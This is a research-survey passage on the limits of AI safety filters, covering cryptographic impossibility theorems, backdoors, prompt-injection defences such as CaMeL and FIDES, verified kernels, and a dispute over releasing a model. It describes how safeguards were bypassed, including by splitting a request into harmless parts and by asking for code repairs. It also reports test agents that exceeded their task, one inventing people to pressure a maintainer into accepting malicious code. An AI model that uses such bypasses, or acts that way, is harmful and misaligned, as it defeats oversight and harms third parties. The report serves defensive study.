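A filter that reads answers has more evidence of harm than one that reads only prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise in an answer, so their second theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

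For any sufficiently varied model, the theorem constructs a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than either model. Applying the standard requires solving a puzzle hidden in the answer. Ball and colleagues interpret the standard as representing the outside world, where an answer's consequences may take far longer to appear than any filter can run.

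This theorem is less informative about deployed systems than the one on prompts, because its standard of harm is as artificial as its model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction as a covert channel, in which the model's output contains a secret message that only the standard of harm can decode. The paper adds that such a model violates its requirement that a system behave properly when nobody is attacking it. Most filters target harms such as instructions for making a weapon, which experts can often recognise by reading the answer. The theorem doesn't rule out a good filter for those harms. It applies better to advice whose effects nobody can foresee.

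Ball and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They compare a filtered model to a brain in a vat, with separate devices controlling what goes in and out. They also apply this conclusion to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use a cautious AI without goals of its own as a guardrail for a more powerful, untrusted one. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it guards. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system.

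The theorems show that no weaker judge outside the model can work for every model, but not that moving the judgement inside the model makes a system safe. Refusal training already puts the judgement inside, and jailbreaks still get past it.

### How well the premises fit real systems

The formal theorem applies only to filters with much less computing power than the model. If the model takes about $t$ steps to produce a token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $t$ were $10^{12}$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the limit would be a million steps, or a millionth of the model's work, so the theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. The 2026 version of the paper goes further than the theorem when it concludes that filtering requires "computational resources comparable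 to those used for the LLM itself". That conclusion may still be right, since nobody knows how to do the squarings much faster than one at a time, but it needs a stronger assumption.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let through 79%. The theorem doesn't explain these poor results, because Llama Guard 2 was larger than two of the three models in the experiment and missed the same prompts whichever model it was protecting.

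Whether a filter can see the model's internals depends on who runs the filter. A regulator, or a customer who rents another company's model, usually can't see them, but the developer can. In the constructed model, the harmful request appears in plain form once the model has solved the puzzle, so the developer's filter could find it by monitoring the model's computation.

The cryptographic assumption is probably the safest of the premises. Anyone who could factor $n$ could use the maker's shortcut, but an attacker can choose an $n$ well beyond current factoring records. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Cryptographers have built other puzzles from lattice problems that may resist quantum computers, but the 2025 paper left open whether its main theorem extends to them.

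The premise most open to doubt is that the model is specially built. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that every model, or any model now in use, is one. The "always" in Quanta Magazine's headline is therefore too strong. Ball and colleagues argue that a single example is enough for their purpose, because a filter imposed from outside has to work whatever is inside the model. That is a good argument against certifying a filter once for use with any model. But a company protecting one particular model only needs a filter that works for that model, and the theorem doesn't show that such a filter will fail.

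*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) examines whether such a model could arise unintentionally. One objection it considers to related cryptographic results is that ordinary training "is not a cryptographer" and won't invent elaborate hiding mechanisms by accident. The paper hypothesizes that safety training could itself push a model towards hiding things, and tests this on one controlled task.

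Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, using only the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. When the trigger was too hard for the defender to learn, the model couldn't learn it either. The result doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness used in training. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice.

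Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly foreshadowed real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. One example can't show how often this happens, because nobody records the contrived weaknesses that never mattered. Within months, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze and colleagues, 2025) provided more direct evidence by showing that attackers could exploit the gap in computing power between the filter and the model in several commercial chatbots.

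Those chatbots had no specially planted mechanism, only a general ability to follow complicated instructions. But an ordinary model has to get its instructions from the prompt, where a filter may detect them. The theorem's guarantee that hostile prompts look harmless therefore doesn't cover this attack, and a company can learn to block it, though this means also refusing some unusual but harmless requests.

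### Three other limits

Ball and colleagues' prompt theorem doesn't rule out that a stronger filter would work. Other results concern different weaknesses, and a stronger filter wouldn't help with some of them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model without any filter. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved part $P_+$ and a badly behaved part $P_-$, where the bad part starts with a small weight $\alpha$. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is following its bad part are

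$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that is more typical of the bad part raises these odds. If each sentence multiplies them by $e^{\beta}$, about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences make the two parts equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, this takes 14 sentences if $\alpha$ is one in a million and 28 if it is one in a trillion, so training that makes the bad part a million times rarer would only double the length of the prompt needed.

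Wolf and colleagues conclude that some prompt can bring out any behaviour that keeps a positive probability. However, their theorem assumes that the model contains a distinct badly behaved part and that each further sentence continues to distinguish it from the rest of the model. Experiments on Meta's LLaMA models supported some of these assumptions, but the assumptions may hold less well for other models. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make the prompt as long as necessary, so a limit on length or a filter in front of the model could still prevent the attack.

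Dutt and colleagues combine this idea with filtering. They argue that if training only makes harmful outputs rarer, a filter with limited computing power may never remove them all. In their tests on current models, the rate of harmful outputs fell as they gave the filters more queries, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because they identified harmful outputs by keywords and their filters used simple rules. The remaining harmful outputs could come from crude filters or labelling mistakes.

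A filter can also judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that an attacker can ask for permitted parts in separate conversations and assemble them into a forbidden whole. For example, a museum's chatbot might be allowed to describe any one room but not to give out a security plan of the building. Someone who asks about each room in turn can draw the plan. In the extreme case, a filter that permits even two different outputs could let any text through one bit at a time, provided the model can follow the necessary instructions.

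A bigger filter doesn't help if each answer is harmless by itself. However, the attacker must know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, and Glukhov and colleagues note that this knowledge may be most of what the attacker was missing. Skilled people therefore pose a greater danger than novices. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring that connects separate conversations could catch some of these attacks, but it requires the company to keep records of what its customers ask, and an attacker can use several accounts.

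Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a user might know any reversible code, a filter that sees only the answer must allow everything or block everything, because any permitted text could encode a forbidden one. This is a worst-case result. A real model may not be able to apply a complicated code reliably, and a filter that also sees the prompt may detect the request to use one.

### What undecidability shows

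Some writers make a more sweeping argument from Rice's theorem. The theorem, proved in 1953, is that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a standard proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. For any harmless program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ to the end and then does the harmful thing. The new program is harmful if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

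*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to a checker for arbitrary AI models. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a similar conclusion about guardrails. By that theorem, any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

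These arguments don't settle the question for a deployed system, which has limited memory and accepts inputs of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues, who use Rice's theorem, acknowledge that it "does not technically apply" to such a system. In principle, someone could run a deterministic model on every possible input and check each answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, this would take about $10^{4{,}699}$ runs. This is infeasible, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can sometimes reduce.

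Even for unlimited programs, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works on all of them. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it doesn't rule out a decision in a particular case. The verifiers that proved properties of VGG16 were deciding particular cases. The theorem also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a design that is easy to check.

### Ways around, and what they cost

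The way around the prompt theorem that takes the least compute is to let the filter read the model's internal activity, as the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does. The main drawback is that the filter needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders have to rely on the developer. For this reason, Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to the weights.

Access to a model makes detection possible but does not guarantee it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues about one simple type of machine-learning model. The proof shows that if a certain lattice problem is hard, someone can give such a model a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. Nobody has shown that the same construction works for large language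 models.

A company could instead use a filter as powerful as the model. If the filter did as much work on each request as the model, computing costs would roughly double and users would wait longer. The company would also have to secure the filter, which could share the model's weaknesses if it came from the same training. But the filter's job is narrower, since it only has to output yes or no. Villa and colleagues prove that a generator and a filter that are each secure for their own task are secure in combination. Their proof assumes the filter is secure, and they suggest that a filter about as complex as the generator may be inevitable.

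A weak checker can sometimes do better if the strong model has to prove its answer. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the model questions that would expose a false claim with high probability. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to tasks that depend on many human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. In one of its methods, the checker looks at only a random sample of the judgements, which works if the final result would stay the same even if a small share of them were wrong. By the rule of three, about 300 random checks are enough to catch an error rate above 1%, however long the contract is.

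*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that the checker can return the model to an earlier state and ask a different question, and the model will not remember the first attempt. People who question human witnesses don't have this advantage.

Spot checks are poorly suited to security, however. A single dangerous passage makes the claim "no passage in this answer is dangerous" false, and a sample could easily miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation. The difficult cases are exactly those whose result depends on every judgement being right.

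Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that avoids the problem of interpreting prompts by accepting only approved ones and returning only approved answers. If there are 1,000 approved prompts, staff can check all 1,000 answers. But users can't ask anything new, which removes most of what makes a language model useful. The system might suit a bank's help page, but not a research assistant. Checking combinations of prompts also takes far more work, because a user who can ask five questions in a row has $10^{15}$ possible sequences.

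The remaining option is to limit what the model can do instead of what it can say. *Containment Verification* (2026) assumes that the model might request any action, and proves that the software around it carries out only those that a policy allows. This guarantee holds regardless of hidden messages in the prompt or the model's computing power. However, the proof covers only the kinds of action represented in it, and it can't stop a person from acting on a dangerous answer.

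## Proving limits on what the whole system can do

To send an email, an AI agent outputs a request, and an ordinary program, often called a harness, decides whether to carry it out. Proofs like the one in *Containment Verification* cover only the harness, which is far smaller than the model and has rules that are easier to state exactly.

Let $H$ be the harness, $M$ a model, $e$ everything that reaches the system from outside, and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of action sequences that a policy allows. The aim is to prove that

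$$\forall M,\ \forall e:\quad \mathrm{actions}(H, M, e) \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The theorem holds for every $M$, including jailbroken models, models with hidden backdoors and future models, so the size of the network doesn't matter. The system's vulnerability to attacks through the model is zero if an attacker can succeed only by causing an action outside $\mathcal{P}$. The theorem gives no bound when an attacker can succeed with actions that $\mathcal{P}$ allows.

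Some security engineers recommend the same approach without the theorem. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. These limits make agents less general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

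### An email agent that reads a hostile message

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. Willison explains it with the example of an email agent in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to forward the whole mailbox.

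1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the email and labels it with its source.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
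4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy. If the user's rules already trust the recipient, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the agent asks the user.

The instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no forwarding step and the model that could have added one never reads the email. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but CaMeL's policy check catches this. Willison's earlier design, the 2023 dual-LLM pattern, also separated the two models but had no labels, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

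Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text.

People still have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such rules himself. Users who are asked for approval too often also learn to click "yes" without reading, and then the last check in the example fails. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. If the user asks for a summary of the email, the attacker may be able to control what the summary says.

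### What the labels guarantee

Microsoft's FIDES uses labels more flexibly than CaMeL, whose privileged model writes its whole program before seeing any data. The planning model in FIDES can see results as they arrive, as long as they are trusted. FIDES stores untrusted data in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data.

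The harness then applies two rules before each tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Information may go only to people its label allows to read it.

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. If the user says "check my email for a meeting request and put it in my calendar", the plan depends on whether the inbox contains one. FIDES can send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question and reveal only the answer to the planner, so a hostile email can influence the plan by at most one bit. That is harmless when the answer decides whether to add a calendar entry, but it would be dangerous if the answer decided whether to approve a payment.

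Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The policy provides the security, and FIDES's other mechanisms are meant to let the agent complete more tasks.

| Tasks completed, with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
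| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

A simple average over the four columns falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids, so even a better model can't complete them under that policy.

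The count of zero successful attacks also depends on judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues examined them and counted none, because the policy allowed the actions, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing confidential. That is reasonable, but it means an attack counts as successful only if it violates the policy.

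FIDES's theorem guarantees only explicit secrecy, a property that covers direct flows of information. For a fixed sequence of agent actions, explicit secrecy requires that changing the secret data would not change anything an outsider can see. The sequence itself may still depend on the secrets. If an agent reads a medical file and then books a cancer specialist, someone who sees the booking can guess the diagnosis even though no text from the file has leaked. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

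### Where the tracking stops

Labels protect data only where the harness applies them correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable "secret" when the program changes it because of secret data, but in one of the leaks, an unchanged variable reveals the secret. For example, a line of code might change a variable only if a secret balance is low. If the variable stays the same, the balance must be high, but CaMeL doesn't label the variable because the line never ran. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

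The second leak is in an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop allows repeated attempts. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-dollar balance up to about a million dollars.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every computation passes the labels on. They proved noninterference, which means that if two sets of inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer's view has the same probability distribution in both cases, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, verified each step of the proof. The theorems describe the program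 that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the proved design.

Their agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score, a much larger loss than the seven points Debenedetti and colleagues reported across the whole benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against the new agent. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the flow of labelled data, because the benchmark counts whether the attacker's goal came about. The language also lets programmers deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted. Each exception is visible in the code, so a reviewer can find it but still has to decide whether it is wise.

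Separately secured agents can also be insecure together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a message sender. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator and database reader kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the message sender, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request from its user. The message sender obeyed the hostile instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

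The agents in this experiment had no policy on who could receive email, and a good one might have blocked the message. But even though each agent alone met the guarantee that outside data cannot add steps to the plan, the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what agents can do, this failure occurs in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

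On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attack built for the gap between agents got past the separate protection, which someone who saw only the 0.2% might have judged good enough. Agents also complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop is smaller with stronger models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the security of combined components among the field's open problems.

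Fixed plans become unwieldy when an agent operates a computer through its screen, as a person would. The plan has to cover windows and error messages that the planner hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for such tasks, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

When the limit is outside the model, testers can test it without finding a good attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes the attacker already controls the model, and inserts the malicious tool call directly. A blocked call is then evidence about the harness, whereas in ordinary red-teaming a failed attack might only mean that the attack was too weak to persuade the model. The system's checks reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving some of the actions.

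### What a verified kernel proves

A harness runs on an operating system, and an attacker who controls the operating system can ignore the harness. The most important part of the operating system is the kernel, which decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein and colleagues described the first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel in *seL4* (2009). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years to produce and has about 200,000 lines, all checked by a computer.

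The theorem is that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. That rules out whole kinds of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors, and showed that the kernel keeps programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. seL4 grants permission through capabilities, which are tokens that a program can hold and pass on but can't forge.

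The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Some of these assumptions can fail. Certain devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so they can bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts their access. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which recover secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. The seL4 proofs do not model this timing, so they do not show whether a system is vulnerable to Spectre.

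Another assumption is that the system's permissions were chosen well, because the theorem guarantees only that seL4 enforces them. If an engineer gives the program that runs an AI agent a capability for the network card, seL4 will correctly let the agent use the network, even if that access is unwise.

Even so, a verified kernel greatly reduces what has to be trusted. In a US defence research programme, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a red team full control of one of its software compartments. The red team couldn't get from there to the flight controls. A failed attack is weak evidence on its own, but it counts for more alongside a proof because it tests the assumptions about hardware and configuration that the proof depends on.

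### When the permissions are too wide

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned how much depends on which permissions AI agents are given. It was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to hack them, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in a sandbox isolated from the institute's other computers, but had open access to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

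In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

No agent escaped from the sandbox or tried to. A proof that the sandbox was secure would have been correct, and the incident would have happened anyway, because the harness permitted every connection the agents made. This policy was too broad for its purpose. A narrower rule could have let the agents read from the internet, as downloading a tool requires, while blocking most of the writes needed to post code or message strangers.

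AISI cautions that the test conditions were unusual. The developers' filters for hacking were off, and an error in some instructions led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It paused its riskiest tests. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring of agents as they run.

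### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from a harness to an AI system's effects on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that such proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even an extremely intelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. They propose building hardware that runs software only after checking a proof that it meets human requirements. AI would do most of the work of writing the software and finding the proofs. People wouldn't need to trust that AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

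*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may be about probabilities, such as showing that the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

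In a toy example, a reservoir overflows if its level passes 100. Rain adds at most 3 units an hour, and a gate can release up to 4. An AI decides how much to release, but a small program overrides it and opens the gate fully whenever the level is above 95. The world model is the limit on rain and the capacity of the gate. The specification is that the level never passes 100.

The proof has two cases. If an hour starts with the level at 95 or below, it ends at 98 or below, whatever the AI does. If it starts between 95 and 98, the gate releases 4 units while at most 3 arrive, so the level falls. A level that starts at 98 or below therefore never rises above 98. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it holds even if the AI is a giant neural network that nobody understands.

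Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) assigned £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind, an AI workflow that would produce verified controllers for uses such as running an electricity grid. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund a separate organisation for the machine-learning part, because general-purpose models were improving quickly without it. It shifted the programme towards mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Nobody has yet produced a certificate of this kind for a general-purpose chatbot.

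### Objections to the programme

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof concerns symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. If a storm brings 6 units of rain an hour to the toy reservoir, a level of 97 rises to 99 and then to 101, and the reservoir overflows. The proof is still valid, because the only error is in the world model.

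Dickson adds that the threats people fear most involve systems far harder to model than a reservoir. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it behaves in a human body, and proving that a message won't manipulate its reader would require a model of the reader. Even a good model would need measurements of the body's or reader's current state, which nobody can take in enough detail. A proof about a machine also becomes worthless if somebody tampers with it, so inspectors would have to keep checking the machine.

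Ammann (2025), who works on Safeguarded AI, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the programme claims guarantees only relative to a model that people can inspect and criticise, not certainty about the world. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft this way. The model also doesn't have to be accurate in every detail if it errs on the side of caution. The reservoir's keepers, for example, need only an upper limit on rain, not a weather forecast, and they can set that limit well above the record.

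This answer works well for engineered systems with a few measurable quantities, and it supports certificates for electricity grids. It is much weaker for biology and persuasion, where nobody knows what a cautious limit would look like. A model that allowed for every possible effect of a message on a reader would probably rule out all messages, so the answer does not so far support certificates for chatbots.

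A second objection is that the specification of harm may be incomplete. The reservoir's specification doesn't mention the village downstream, so an AI that keeps the gate fully open and floods the village satisfies it. Someone can add a limit on the flow, and then a rule for drought, but no proof will show which rule is still missing. Supporters reply that specifications can start small and cover only the worst outcomes, and that AI can help people find gaps. Both would help, but the attackers in this report look for harms that the specification's writers overlooked, so they can exploit the gaps that remain.

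Scale is the easiest objection to answer. The largest networks in the 2026 verification contest were thousands of times smaller than leading language models, but neither the reservoir proof nor the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES require verifying a network. Scaling these methods is difficult instead because of the size of the world model and the number of rules.

### Cheaper proofs and the remaining work

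For decades, the main practical reason not to verify software was the amount of work that proofs took. The seL4 team wrote about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. AI now writes long proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI because a small, well-tested program checks each proof. In September 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* reported that general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the specifications in one programming language, but only 27% in Lean.

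By 2026 AI was verifying parts of realistic software. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes how Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Gopinathan (2026) then ran the new program on many automatically generated inputs and found two bugs. One was in Lean's supporting software, which was assumed to be correct in the proofs. The other was in a part of the program that nobody had verified. Gopinathan found no memory errors in the verified code.

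Both results are encouraging about proofs but provide little evidence about specifications. The compression theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, because it doesn't require the file to get smaller. Readers have to notice that omission, which is obvious for compression but may not be for a rule about dangerous behaviour. A careless or hostile AI that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a statement that is easy to prove and looks stronger than it is.

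Reading the specification is therefore the part of the work that people must do themselves, and it may be long. The specification of seL4 runs to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. When proofs take less work, people can revise a specification often, because AI can repair the proof after each change. They can also verify more of the software that a harness depends on, which would close some routes around the harness. But even if proofs took no work, FIDES would still refuse to follow the instructions in a bill, the internet access in AISI's test would still have been too broad, and there would still be no formal definition of a dangerous answer.

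### What a provable floor would need

The requirements below apply to a deployed model that talks to the public and uses tools. An item counts as existing if someone has built it for a working system, even if few companies use it.

| Requirement | Does it exist? | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model that covers every route to the model's abilities | Partly | Developers can describe their own routes, but a proof about a harness doesn't cover stolen weights or other companies' models |
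| One checkpoint that every action must pass through | Yes, for agents with a fixed set of tools | Plans become much longer and more complex for agents that operate a screen |
| Exact rules for actions and data | Yes, for rules on recipients and sources | People must write and maintain the rules, and strict ones block useful tasks |
| Correct labels on incoming data | Partly | FIDES assumes that labels are available or can be worked out from context |
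| A proof that the harness enforces its rules whatever the model outputs | Yes, in research | Garby and colleagues have one that a computer has checked |
| The same guarantee when several agents work together | Partly | Multi-CaMeL covers agents in a hierarchy and has passed benchmark tests |
| Verified software underneath the harness | Partly | seL4 exists, but most AI systems run on large operating systems without such proofs |
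| Hardware and settings that match the proof's assumptions | Partly | Engineers can inspect them, but timing leaks and configuration errors remain |
| A world model for the physical effects of actions | Only for narrow engineered systems | Nobody has an adequate model of human biology or behaviour |
| An exact definition of a dangerous answer | No | Filters and human judges stand in for one, and only testing can measure their errors |

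## What evidence should be enough to release a model

Nobody can yet prove that a public chatbot meets a minimum level of security, so companies and governments have to decide whether to release models based on weaker evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government read the same report about Claude Fable 5 and drew opposite conclusions.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on the safeguards Anthropic had added. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about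 the launch in advance and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs.

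Anthropic's account adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw. The same script can help a defender check a patch or an attacker begin a break-in. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concerns centred on these "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them.

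On the afternoon of June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and, according to a source at the company, did not explain the threat. Anthropic kept the models running. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

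Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)). WIRED reported that officials wanted safeguards that could not be bypassed. The government also ran its own tests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its changes inadequate.

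The agencies' judgement is the best public evidence for the government's side, because both employ specialists and neither has a stake in Anthropic's sales. But it comes from one unnamed official, and outsiders had little to check it against. Wall Street Journal reporter Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that the government had released few details of what Amazon found.

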